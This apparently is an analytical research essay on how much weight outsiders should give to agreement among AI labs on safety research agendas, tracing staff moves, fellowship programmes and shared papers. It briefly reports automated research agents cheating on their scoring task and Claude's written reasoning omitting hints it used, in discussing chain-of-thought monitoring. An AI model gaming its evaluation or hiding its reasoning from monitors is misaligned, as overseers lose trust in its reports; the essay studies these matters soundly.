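OpenAI's decision to help pay for the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's research fund, is of this kind. If the fund's managers choose projects without consulting OpenAI, its contribution is some evidence that OpenAI thinks the institute picks research well, although the company may also want good relations with the government. The contribution is no further evidence about any particular project. Barnett makes the same point about a student who satisfies himself that his neighbour is good at logic and then copies her exam answers. His good opinion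 of her would be just as informative if he had missed the exam. Listing OpenAI as a backer of every project the fund supports would count its one judgement about the institute many times.

Meta-expertise also has limits. In an article quoted in *Have You Heard?* (Dentith 2013), Coady argues that a widespread rumour has probably been "thought plausible by a large number of reliable people". Alexandra replies that a group that shares false beliefs will find false claims plausible. Research has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but Alexandra points out that workplaces are unusual because the hearers care whether the rumour is true, several of them are likely to have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. Lab researchers probably know whose results hold up, and they care about the answer. But nobody yet has direct information about whether a method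 will work on much more capable models. This is the most important question, and the labs' filtering is weakest on it.

### Following and checking

Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection concerns people who get a belief from someone else but still think about it. As Barnett recounts, she distinguishes parroting from "autonomous" dependence, in which a person assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already believe. She agrees that a parroted opinion adds nothing, but thinks an autonomous follower's opinion usually adds something.

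Barnett argues that agreement between connected sources is informative if an outsider couldn't have predicted it with certainty. For example, if a student double-checks his neighbour's answers and corrects half of her mistakes, his agreement is informative because he might have changed the answer. It wouldn't be informative if he double-checked everything but never changed an answer. Similarly, if a lab's internal review has never stopped an agenda that a respected rival had adopted, its approval is weak evidence, however long the review took.

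Anthropic's part in the July 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring is a good test of Lackey's view. People from many institutions wrote the paper together, but the Anthropic employees who signed it had evidence beyond their co-authors' word, because their company had already published its hint test, in which Claude's written reasoning usually left out the hints it had been given. They may have weighed that result and still thought monitoring worth improving. But if they would have signed whatever the test found, the test gives their signatures no extra weight. Either way, their support is better evidence that monitoring deserves study than that it works.

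Goldman's condition holds in all these cases if an outsider applies it to what they know. Lackey's careful follower satisfies it, as the fourth row of the table shows. It fails only when people treat it as a rule about contact. For example, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut. This method is right 90% of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. Even if each person discovered it without meeting any of the others, all their verdicts together are no stronger evidence than a single verdict.

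### When knowledge best explains a consensus

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller objects to Goldman for a different reason. People who deliberate and divide up the work often reach better-supported conclusions than people working alone, even though they come to depend on each other's results. Miller therefore judges the agreement as a whole, and asks whether shared knowledge best explains it.

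The alternatives include luck, bias and agreement for show. One of his examples is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and believed the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus that meets three conditions, each a matter of degree. One condition, which he calls social calibration, is that the parties share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, for instance, endorsed terms such as "reproductive rights" while leaving their meaning open. The labs' agreement on interpretability has the same problem, since Anthropic and DeepMind expect different things from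 interpretability. Their agreement on chain-of-thought monitoring meets the condition better, because everyone means roughly the same thing by reading a model's written reasoning.

Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and the group isn't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Scientists trust a pattern more if it shows up under different types of microscope, because a fault in one instrument is then unlikely to explain it. Chain-of-thought monitoring meets this condition only partly. Anthropic published unfavourable results, but several labs have tested the method on similar reasoning models, which makes their evidence less varied. Outsiders also can't tell whether the labs have unpublished evidence against the method.

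The labs do worst on the last condition, social diversity. Miller asks readers to imagine that several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies helped fund every one. The funding would then explain the agreement better than knowledge does, despite the variety of evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all belong to companies that sell AI models, so their agreement can't rule out a bias from that shared commercial interest. Support from academics and government institutes would help to the extent that they don't depend on the labs for money, jobs or access to models.

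A consensus can be wrong even when the people who share it have different motives. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists wrongly believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, most of which are caused by bacteria. Miller gives several unrelated reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. Similarly, three labs can choose the same agenda for different reasons without any of those reasons being good evidence.

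### The case for trusting the labs

The best argument for giving the labs' agreement more weight is that they have evidence outsiders lack. A lab can test a monitoring method on models it hasn't released, so its choice of agenda may reflect unpublished results. Secrecy can also make the labs more independent, because a result that stays inside OpenAI can't influence Anthropic. If private tests cut a lab's chance of adopting a bad agenda from 0.3 to 0.15, one adoption would have a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 2, and three independent adoptions would have a ratio of 64.

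But an outsider sees only the adoption and can't tell whether the lab ran a test first. If labs ran such tests for one agenda in four, the ratio for a single adoption would be about 2.3, hardly more than if they ran none. The lab also decides which results to release. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The drug companies may have tested more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but someone who sees only the published conclusions can't rule bias out. Even honest private tests are mostly limited to today's models.

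Labs are also rivals, with a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Goldman allows that a novice may presume some independence among scientists who can be expected to criticise one another. If a lab's agenda goes unchallenged, its rivals may have looked for flaws and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely rivals were to criticise a bad agenda publicly. Suppose nobody would criticise a good one. If a bad agenda had a 60% chance of drawing public criticism from a rival, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 in the agenda's favour. If the chance were only 10%, the ratio would be about 1.1.

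For an agenda that all the labs share, the lower figure seems more realistic. A company gains by showing that a competitor's product is unsafe, but it gains little by discrediting a method its own staff are working on. Labs do sometimes publish such criticism. But in the hint test, Anthropic's own model did worse than DeepSeek's R1, so rivalry is a poor explanation for why Anthropic published the result. Scientific norms probably explain it better, and they would be a reason to trust the researchers even if the companies didn't compete.

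Shared training can spread knowledge as well as error, so researchers taught by the same people may agree because their teachers were right. If good training meant that each lab adopted good agendas with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.2, a single adoption would have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as two independent adoptions combined in the running example. An outsider should then trust each lab more, but still discount agreement from the second and third labs because they may share mistakes their teachers passed on.

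This argument is strongest on questions where the teachers have already learned from their mistakes. A researcher who has watched many training runs fail can pass on real knowledge about how to train a model. Nobody has comparable experience of supervising systems much more capable than people, so researchers with the same teachers may share little more than guesses about how to do it.

### Signs that a lab tested an agenda itself

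A lab's agreement would be most convincing if the lab had run its own experiment, using a method or data that the agenda's originators had not used, and then adjusted its commitment to match the result. DeepMind's interpretability team came close to this when it tested sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a model, and then cut back its work on them. If a lab has dropped one agenda after testing it, its support for others is also more informative, because outsiders know it is willing to reject an agenda.

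A lab's decision to continue with an agenda after a test is harder to interpret as evidence, because the lab might have continued whatever the result. It could remove most of this doubt by announcing beforehand what result would make it stop. For chain-of-thought monitoring, that might be the monitor missing more than a set share of deliberately planted misbehaviour. Starting a team, hiring staff or signing a joint statement is much weaker evidence, because a lab that had simply copied its rival could do these things too.

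## Staff who move between labs

A lab that starts a safety team may have judged the research for itself, or it may have hired the person who led the same research at a rival. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic. He announced that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission" there (Fortune, 2024). Anyone counting the companies behind that mission could now add Anthropic, although the same person was in charge of the work.

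### How a move carries an agenda

Researchers who change labs bring their beliefs about what works. Some of those beliefs may rest on experiments the old lab never published, so the new lab can gain evidence by hiring. But researchers also bring hunches they have never tested, and their new colleagues may struggle to tell which beliefs have evidence behind them. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was reportedly holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months. Such a clause delays the move but probably doesn't change what the researcher believes.

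When a researcher changes labs, former colleagues often follow. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that two more AlphaFold researchers joined him soon afterwards. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, describe how three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in the same week, two of them to work under the third. These weren't safety teams, but safety researchers can also move together, and a lab that hires three long-time colleagues probably gets fewer than three independent opinions.

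The newcomer then gets staff and a budget. Neowin, relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote that Anthropic employees already working on scalable oversight would report to Leike, who would report to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Those employees had taken up the subject without Leike. Their papers carry Anthropic's name, so a reader who doesn't know the history sees a second company reaching the same view.

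When a researcher takes an agenda to a new lab and the old lab drops it, the number of labs backing it stays the same. If successors at the old lab continue the work, two labs back the agenda, though the new lab may never have compared it with the alternatives.

People often move between labs for reasons that have little to do with whether an agenda is sound. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines the following February. He denied leaving OpenAI over a lack of support for alignment research, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", though departing employees have reasons to be polite. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with pay than anything else. When a lab acquires an agenda by outbidding a rival for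 a researcher, the hire shows that the lab values the researcher but is weaker evidence about the agenda.

### How many people move

Zeki Data, a British data firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports. Nearly two in five therefore went to Anthropic or OpenAI, the two labs whose agreement with DeepMind an outsider might want to count as independent confirmation.

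Zeki also found that the number of researchers and engineers has been growing by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, a team of 100 becomes 252 within a year, so at least 60% of its members at the end of the year joined during that year. The same calculation gives at least 49% for OpenAI and 21% for DeepMind. Many of these newcomers may have come from universities, or from companies with no safety research, but in a lab growing as fast as Anthropic, most people formed their views about research elsewhere.

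An earlier report by the venture capital firm SignalFire showed a similar pattern. In 2025, according to Nolan, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If the ratios compare raw numbers of moves, they partly reflect Anthropic's smaller size, since it had fewer people to lose. But because so many of the moves were to Anthropic, staff moves are more likely to explain its agreement with another lab than agreement between OpenAI and DeepMind.

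Neither dataset isolates safety researchers. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, who have the most say over what a lab studies. One team leader can bring more of a research agenda to a new lab than a hundred engineers who make models run faster.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) looks at leaders instead, mapping the links between about 60 named people and 40 organisations. OpenAI is both the most common origin and the most common destination of the moves it records. OpenAI drew heavily on Google Brain, Google's former deep-learning group, where Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah all worked before joining OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan also claim that safety-minded people who leave OpenAI consistently go to Anthropic or to new ventures, but they support this with examples and give no count.

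The sixty leaders are a hand-picked sample. Selecting people for having founded or run famous labs will probably make those labs look closely linked, because the map leaves out anyone who spent a whole career at one lab without becoming prominent. The map also combines jobs, research collaborations and investments, so an organisation can look central partly because of who funds it. Fletcher and Khan point to a partial exception, the French company Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta. Their study is reasonable evidence that many leaders of these companies have worked together, but it can't show what share of safety researchers have done so.

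Author lists could supply that figure. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*, an index of his publications, lists papers with OpenAI colleagues such as Sutskever and Schulman, and later ones with Kaplan and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Checking the publications of everyone who wrote a lab's safety papers would show how many had already worked on the same topic at a rival. That number would be a better guide to π, the chance that a lab follows a shared source, than a count of departures. Publication dates would need careful handling, because a paper Leike wrote with OpenAI colleagues appeared at a 2025 conference, after he had moved to Anthropic.

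### One agenda at two companies

Leike's agenda of using AI to do alignment research shows how much agreement between labs a single move can explain. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, by Leike and Sutskever, argued that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. They proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then using large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning more capable systems.

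The plan had three parts. First, the team would use AI to help with scalable oversight and study how models behave on tasks nobody could supervise. Second, it would automate the search for problems in a model's behaviour and internal workings. Third, it would deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

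Leike explained his reasoning that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He expected machine learning in general to become very good at designing and running experiments. He thought alignment researchers should work on automating the rest, such as deciding what to study next.

Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024). OpenAI said it had chosen to integrate the work across its research, as reported in Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). At Anthropic, Leike's new team worked on scalable oversight, automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalization. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising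 systems smarter than they are. Leike and his OpenAI colleagues had published a paper on it before he left.

Two years later, Anthropic automated work on the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had nine Claude agents try to improve a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The researchers scored each method from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on the correct answers). Two of them had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

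The result was weaker outside the original test. One of the agents' two leading ideas worked on both mathematics and coding problems, but the other failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated, for example by noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem was often the right one.

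In the follow-up *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of these, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic called the findings early positive signals and cautioned that nobody had tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

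OpenAI also still pursues the idea. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target and says such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Alignment was the sole purpose of the system OpenAI planned in 2023, but by 2026 it was one use of a general AI researcher, which OpenAI would have reason to build even if it doubted the alignment plan.

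The two companies' evidence also leaves open the harder half of Leike's 2023 plan. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human researcher's idea. But people had picked the ten failures and the tests for them, so the agents were choosing only methods, and the result doesn't show that they can choose which questions to study.

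Anthropic's connection to OpenAI is a reason to discount its choice of agenda, but not its experimental results.

### Whether Anthropic was already heading there

Anthropic might have taken up automated alignment research without Leike. It already employed people working on scalable oversight, a main part of the 2023 plan, and had named it as a research theme that year. Leike may have chosen Anthropic because it was already moving toward the research he favored. Progress in AI would also have led the company toward this work, since by 2026 its models could write code and run experiments for days, and a safety team would naturally try them on its own research.

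This explains the general direction well, but not the details. Wen and colleagues used the problem from the OpenAI paper, with that paper's method as a baseline. Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote the OpenAI paper and later both Anthropic studies. Chen and colleagues cite Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan in their first sentence. Scalable oversight is also broader than automated research, and a lab can work on it for years without planning to automate alignment research. Dated plans would help to settle the question. If Anthropic had assigned staff to automating alignment research before May 2024, that would be strong evidence that Leike joined an existing effort.

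Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic simply took over Leike's judgement, and otherwise that it judged the agenda independently. In the running example, the likelihood ratio of the two adoptions together is then

2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 2.5.

This raises the probability that the agenda is good from 30% to about 51%, compared with 46% if Anthropic only copied and 63% if it judged independently. The possibility that Anthropic judged independently therefore adds about five percentage points, and it would have to be nearly certain before the two companies counted as two full judgements.

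Even then, Anthropic's earlier direction might not have been independent of OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had worked there. OpenAI's decision to continue the agenda after 2024 is some further evidence for it, since its two main advocates had left and their successors could have dropped it. But those successors had worked with them and also had other reasons to want an automated researcher.

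### Departures that make labs differ

Staff who leave over a disagreement can make labs less alike. Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of senior OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, Kaplan and Olah, left to found Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan attribute the split to a disagreement about OpenAI's approach to safety, while The Decoder writes that the group objected to a more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019. Had they stayed, they would have had to share a budget and priorities with the colleagues they disagreed with. As a separate company, Anthropic could develop its own methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.

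But a split creates differences only on the subjects people disagree about. Kaplan had studied scaling laws at OpenAI, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power, and Anthropic built its own strategy on that work. If both companies now plan their safety research on the assumption that scaling will keep producing more capable models, part of that agreement dates from before the split. Their agreement is more informative on a question that led the founders to leave, because each company began with reasons to reject the other's answer.

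Leike disagreed with OpenAI about how much priority it gave to safety. He hadn't lost faith in automated alignment research, so his move to Anthropic didn't reflect a disagreement between the two companies about it. Sutskever, who had led an OpenAI team with Leike, went to a company with a quite different strategy from Anthropic's. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything.

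Departures also change the lab that staff leave. Fletcher and Khan argue that departures from OpenAI concentrate safety expertise elsewhere, and that research done there will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. That seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers and anyone at OpenAI can use it. The loss of internal critics may matter more. A lab can agree on an agenda more easily once the people most likely to object have left, so its support is weaker evidence for that agenda.

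Some of this diversity is short-lived. The three researchers who returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026 had been away for about fifteen months.

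## A shared Bay Area community and the same papers

Researchers who have never worked for the same company may still have trained together. Several programmes that train AI safety researchers are based in Berkeley, across the bay from the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the labs supply mentors, money or both.

Research staff at Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit, support the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Fellowship and Constellation's own Astra Fellowship. In a job advertisement, Anthropic calls Constellation its official recruiting partner and says it manages applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April, it offered desks at Constellation "alongside other fellows" and gave a Constellation email address for questions. Fellows sponsored by rival labs can therefore spend months in the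 same building, though both companies also allow remote work.

All three labs offer mentoring through the MATS training programme, which has offices in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. They spend 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, and MATS provides lunch, dinner and, in Berkeley, housing. The people who run these programmes also overlap. For example, Henry Sleight of Constellation built up MATS's London programme and was an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez of Anthropic.

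Anthropic reports that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and that over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company full-time. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25% to 50% for the share of fellows in previous cohorts who received an offer. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists all three labs among the employers of its first cohort.

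| Programme | Place and length | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London, 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Berkeley, London or remote, four months | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
| Astra Fellowship | Berkeley, five months | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
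| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Berkeley or remote, about five months | First cohort finishes in February 2027 |

Only Anthropic gives the share of graduates who went to a particular lab. MATS names all three labs as employers, but its figures don't show how many alumni work at each. Many graduates don't join a lab. Of the 36 people in one MATS extension programme, a third were doing independent research about five months later, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

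### Why people trained alike may choose alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work become so similar. One of their answers, which they called normative isomorphism, was that professionals with the same education and networks bring the same ideas about good work to whichever organisation employs them. Employers strengthen the effect when they recruit from the same few places for the same skills, because their staff become almost interchangeable. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations can converge this way without any evidence that it makes them work better.

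A mentor in AI safety might teach newcomers which problems matter. One of them writes a first paper on such a problem, a lab hires them because of it, and they then propose more work of the same kind. If this happens at three labs, the shared training would help cause the labs' agreement whether or not the mentor was right.

Anthropic's fellowship fits the first step well. Its mentors pitch projects in line with the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentors. Many fellows later work elsewhere, having spent four months on a question that Anthropic considered important.

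Some former MATS fellows describe a similar influence. Thomas Larsen says MATS gave him his own view of which parts of alignment were important. Before that, he says, he had none and was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked maths. Four of the other people whose testimonials MATS publishes had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the other two lead the research organisations Apollo Research and Timaeus.

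But Timaeus is also a counterexample. Its director, Jesse Hoogland, joined Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, became interested in how models develop during training, and helped start a separate agenda on that. MATS lists more than a dozen agendas that its fellows helped develop, from detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested to formalising the abstractions people use. A programme that introduces people to many mentors could make labs' research more varied, especially if its graduates would otherwise have read only the best-known papers.

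Testimonials that a programme chose for its own website can't show which effect is larger. The programmes have counted participants, publications and jobs, but the claim that shared training leads labs to the same agendas is still inferred from those counts. A direct test would compare alumni's research proposals with those of other researchers at the same lab, ideally including proposals the lab rejected.

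### How insular the field is

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the AI safety community's mistakes, eight said it was too insular and four said its members didn't think enough for themselves. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Another, Alex Turner, worried about hero worship of a few thought leaders.

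The eight meant different things by insularity. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers, two thought computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, two objected to jargon, and two wanted more contact with universities. The last complaint bears most directly on labs. Much safety research appears only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where the community discusses its work, so it receives less peer review than conference papers. Researchers at several labs can read the same post within a day, and a mistake in it may reach all of them before a formal reviewer would have seen it.

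We can't infer from these numbers what share of the field holds each view. The interviewer selected people partly for their diversity of opinion, and found nobody available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organisation that several interviewees criticised. Each count is also a minimum, since not every subject came up in every interview. People who say others defer too much may misjudge how much they defer themselves.

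The same interviews show disagreement within the community. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven found a takeover by misaligned AI at least somewhat plausible, and two explicitly rejected that scenario. The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, sees more agreement in how the field spends its resources. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the field's main strategy, measured by people and money, was to build AI systems that speed up alignment research. He credited Jan Leike with the term for such a system, "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), so the idea Leike took from OpenAI to Anthropic has apparently spread well beyond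 both. The host, Nathan Labenz, came away struck by how much well-informed people still disagree.

Both could be right, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still work on the same projects. If so, the labs' agreement on an agenda may reflect what researchers can get funded or make progress on now more than a shared judgment that the agenda will work. Neither man offered a count, and both know the field from the inside. Labenz has donated to MATS, which sponsors his podcast.

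Roytburg and Miller (2025) did a larger study of co-authorship, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for hand-picked keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers on safety, ethics or both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers.

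Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Chains of co-authors linked 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected with random labels.

The overall figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, which suggests that it was calculated differently, either by leaving out researchers who do mixed work or by counting collaborations among them as within-group. Those researchers make up 51% of the network.

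The study also sorted authors by subject rather than employer, so it can't show how often Anthropic's researchers write with OpenAI's. It excluded preprints and company reports, which matter a great deal for a lab like Anthropic that publishes on its own website. The study bears on agreement between labs only indirectly. People who study the present harms of AI are well placed to question safety researchers' assumptions, and if the two groups rarely work together, a safety agenda may reach several labs without those people having questioned it. But critics can also object to papers they didn't help write, and co-authorship doesn't measure how often they do.

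### London and China

DeepMind's agreement with the other labs is evidence against the idea that living and working in the Bay Area explains their shared views. DeepMind was founded in London and is still based there, but its researchers offer MATS fellows the same broad subjects as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. It was also writing safety papers with OpenAI in 2017, four years before MATS began.

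DeepMind is a poor test of whether geography matters, however, because the community is also active in London. The 2024 extension programme ran in London, in Berkeley and remotely, and its members visited DeepMind's London offices. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, mentored a MATS fellow who now heads model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. DeepMind has also had many staff in California since Google merged it with Google Brain in 2023. Its case shows that labs don't need to be neighbours to agree, but it can't separate the community's influence from that of its papers.

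Chinese labs are a better test of whether agreement is independent. MATS names 28 companies, institutes and research groups that have hired its alumni, and none is a Chinese AI company, although the list isn't complete. Chinese researchers have still adopted some of the same methods. DeepSeek used reward models, which score a model's answers, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, according to its January 2025 paper. In 2023 a group at Peking University published Safe RLHF, a method that trains separate models to judge helpfulness and harm. Both build on work that OpenAI and DeepMind had published years earlier, which anyone could learn from the papers.

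For this method, a shared literature is therefore a better explanation than a shared location. But training a model on people's preferences also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so a company would want it for reasons other than safety. An agenda with less commercial value, such as AI control, would be a stronger test. If several Chinese labs had dedicated AI control teams, the most likely explanation would be that they had read the same papers. Commercial incentives would explain more if the labs took up only methods that improve their products.

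Whether labs agree because they share a community or because they read the same papers affects how much weight an outsider should give to the distance between them. If place were the main link, a lab in Hangzhou that backed a Californian agenda would be close to an independent source. But if both labs built their case on the same paper, an error in it could mislead them equally. Place may matter more for unpublished ideas, which people pick up in conversation, and for which new papers get attention.

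### How common reading produces common choices

A researcher who reads an influential paper may adopt its description of the problem, its method or its measure of success. Two labs can therefore make the same choice because their researchers read the same paper.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, shaped how researchers divided up the subject. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, the paper set out a technical agenda of five problems:

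- avoiding negative side effects
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted
- scalable oversight
- exploring safely
- coping with situations unlike those in training

All three labs later did research on scalable oversight. Their agreement that it is a distinct and important problem partly reflects the influence of one paper, two of whose authors went on to help found Anthropic.

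A year later, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train an AI agent to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip. The agent tried various movements, and a person chose the better of two short video clips, over and over. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward the agent tried to maximise. As the agent improved, the person compared new clips. On the tasks in the paper, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

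Researchers later applied the same approach to language models, with written answers in place of video clips. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, DeepMind for its Sparrow chatbot and Anthropic for Claude. The three labs' endorsements of the method are not fully independent, because people at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the original paper together, and Amodei, who co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic. The labs' later experience is more independent. Each trained its own models and could see whether people preferred the answers, so together they provide good evidence that the method produces helpful chatbots. They provide much less evidence that it would keep a system safe if people could no longer judge its work, since each lab would have had to infer that from similar arguments.

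Labs produce a large share of the work that safety researchers cite. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities produced 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies produced 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

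Strauss and colleagues counted citations across all generative AI research, dividing credit among the authors' institutions. They found 119,845 citations to 1,527 company papers and 78,858 to 3,578 university papers, or about 78 per company paper and 22 per university paper. A newcomer who starts with the most cited work will therefore read a lot of research from a few labs, and may later join one of them with a similar idea of which problems are important.

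Heavy citation doesn't prove that this happens. People also cite a paper to criticise it, or because they used the model it introduced. The figures also don't show how often labs cite each other. Comparing the reference lists of the three labs' safety papers would be more informative, particularly if the comparison separated papers whose results a lab relied on from those it only mentioned.

Universities may offset the companies' priorities less than one would expect from their numbers. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and use in medicine. The shares might be close because both groups read the same papers, but Strauss and colleagues point to a more practical obstacle, which is that outside researchers have little access to the companies' data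 on how people use their systems.

### AI research agents as a shared influence

Labs may soon share another source of research ideas, AI research agents that can search the literature, propose studies and sometimes carry them out. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested whether such agents broaden the range of ideas in science.

Tang and Yang defined 155 research areas in twelve fields, from medicine to sociology, and repeatedly drew sets of five related papers from each area. An agent started from one set and had to propose a new question and a method for answering it. They used five ways of organising the work, including a debate between several agents and a tournament between ideas. They ran these with five language models and collected 219,655 usable ideas. They asked the agents for novel ideas, and most of the agents could look up more papers,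 but only those available when the starting papers came out.

To find out where human research went next, Tang and Yang took the most frequent 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, while human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers covered 36.5%. These citing papers didn't count towards the list, and the ideas and papers had almost the same number of keywords each, about 12.

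This result shows that the agents were worse at anticipating popular topics, which isn't the same as being less original. A scientist who ignored fashion would also score badly. The people who wrote the later papers also had an advantage, because they could hear about new work in their field while the agents were restricted to older literature.

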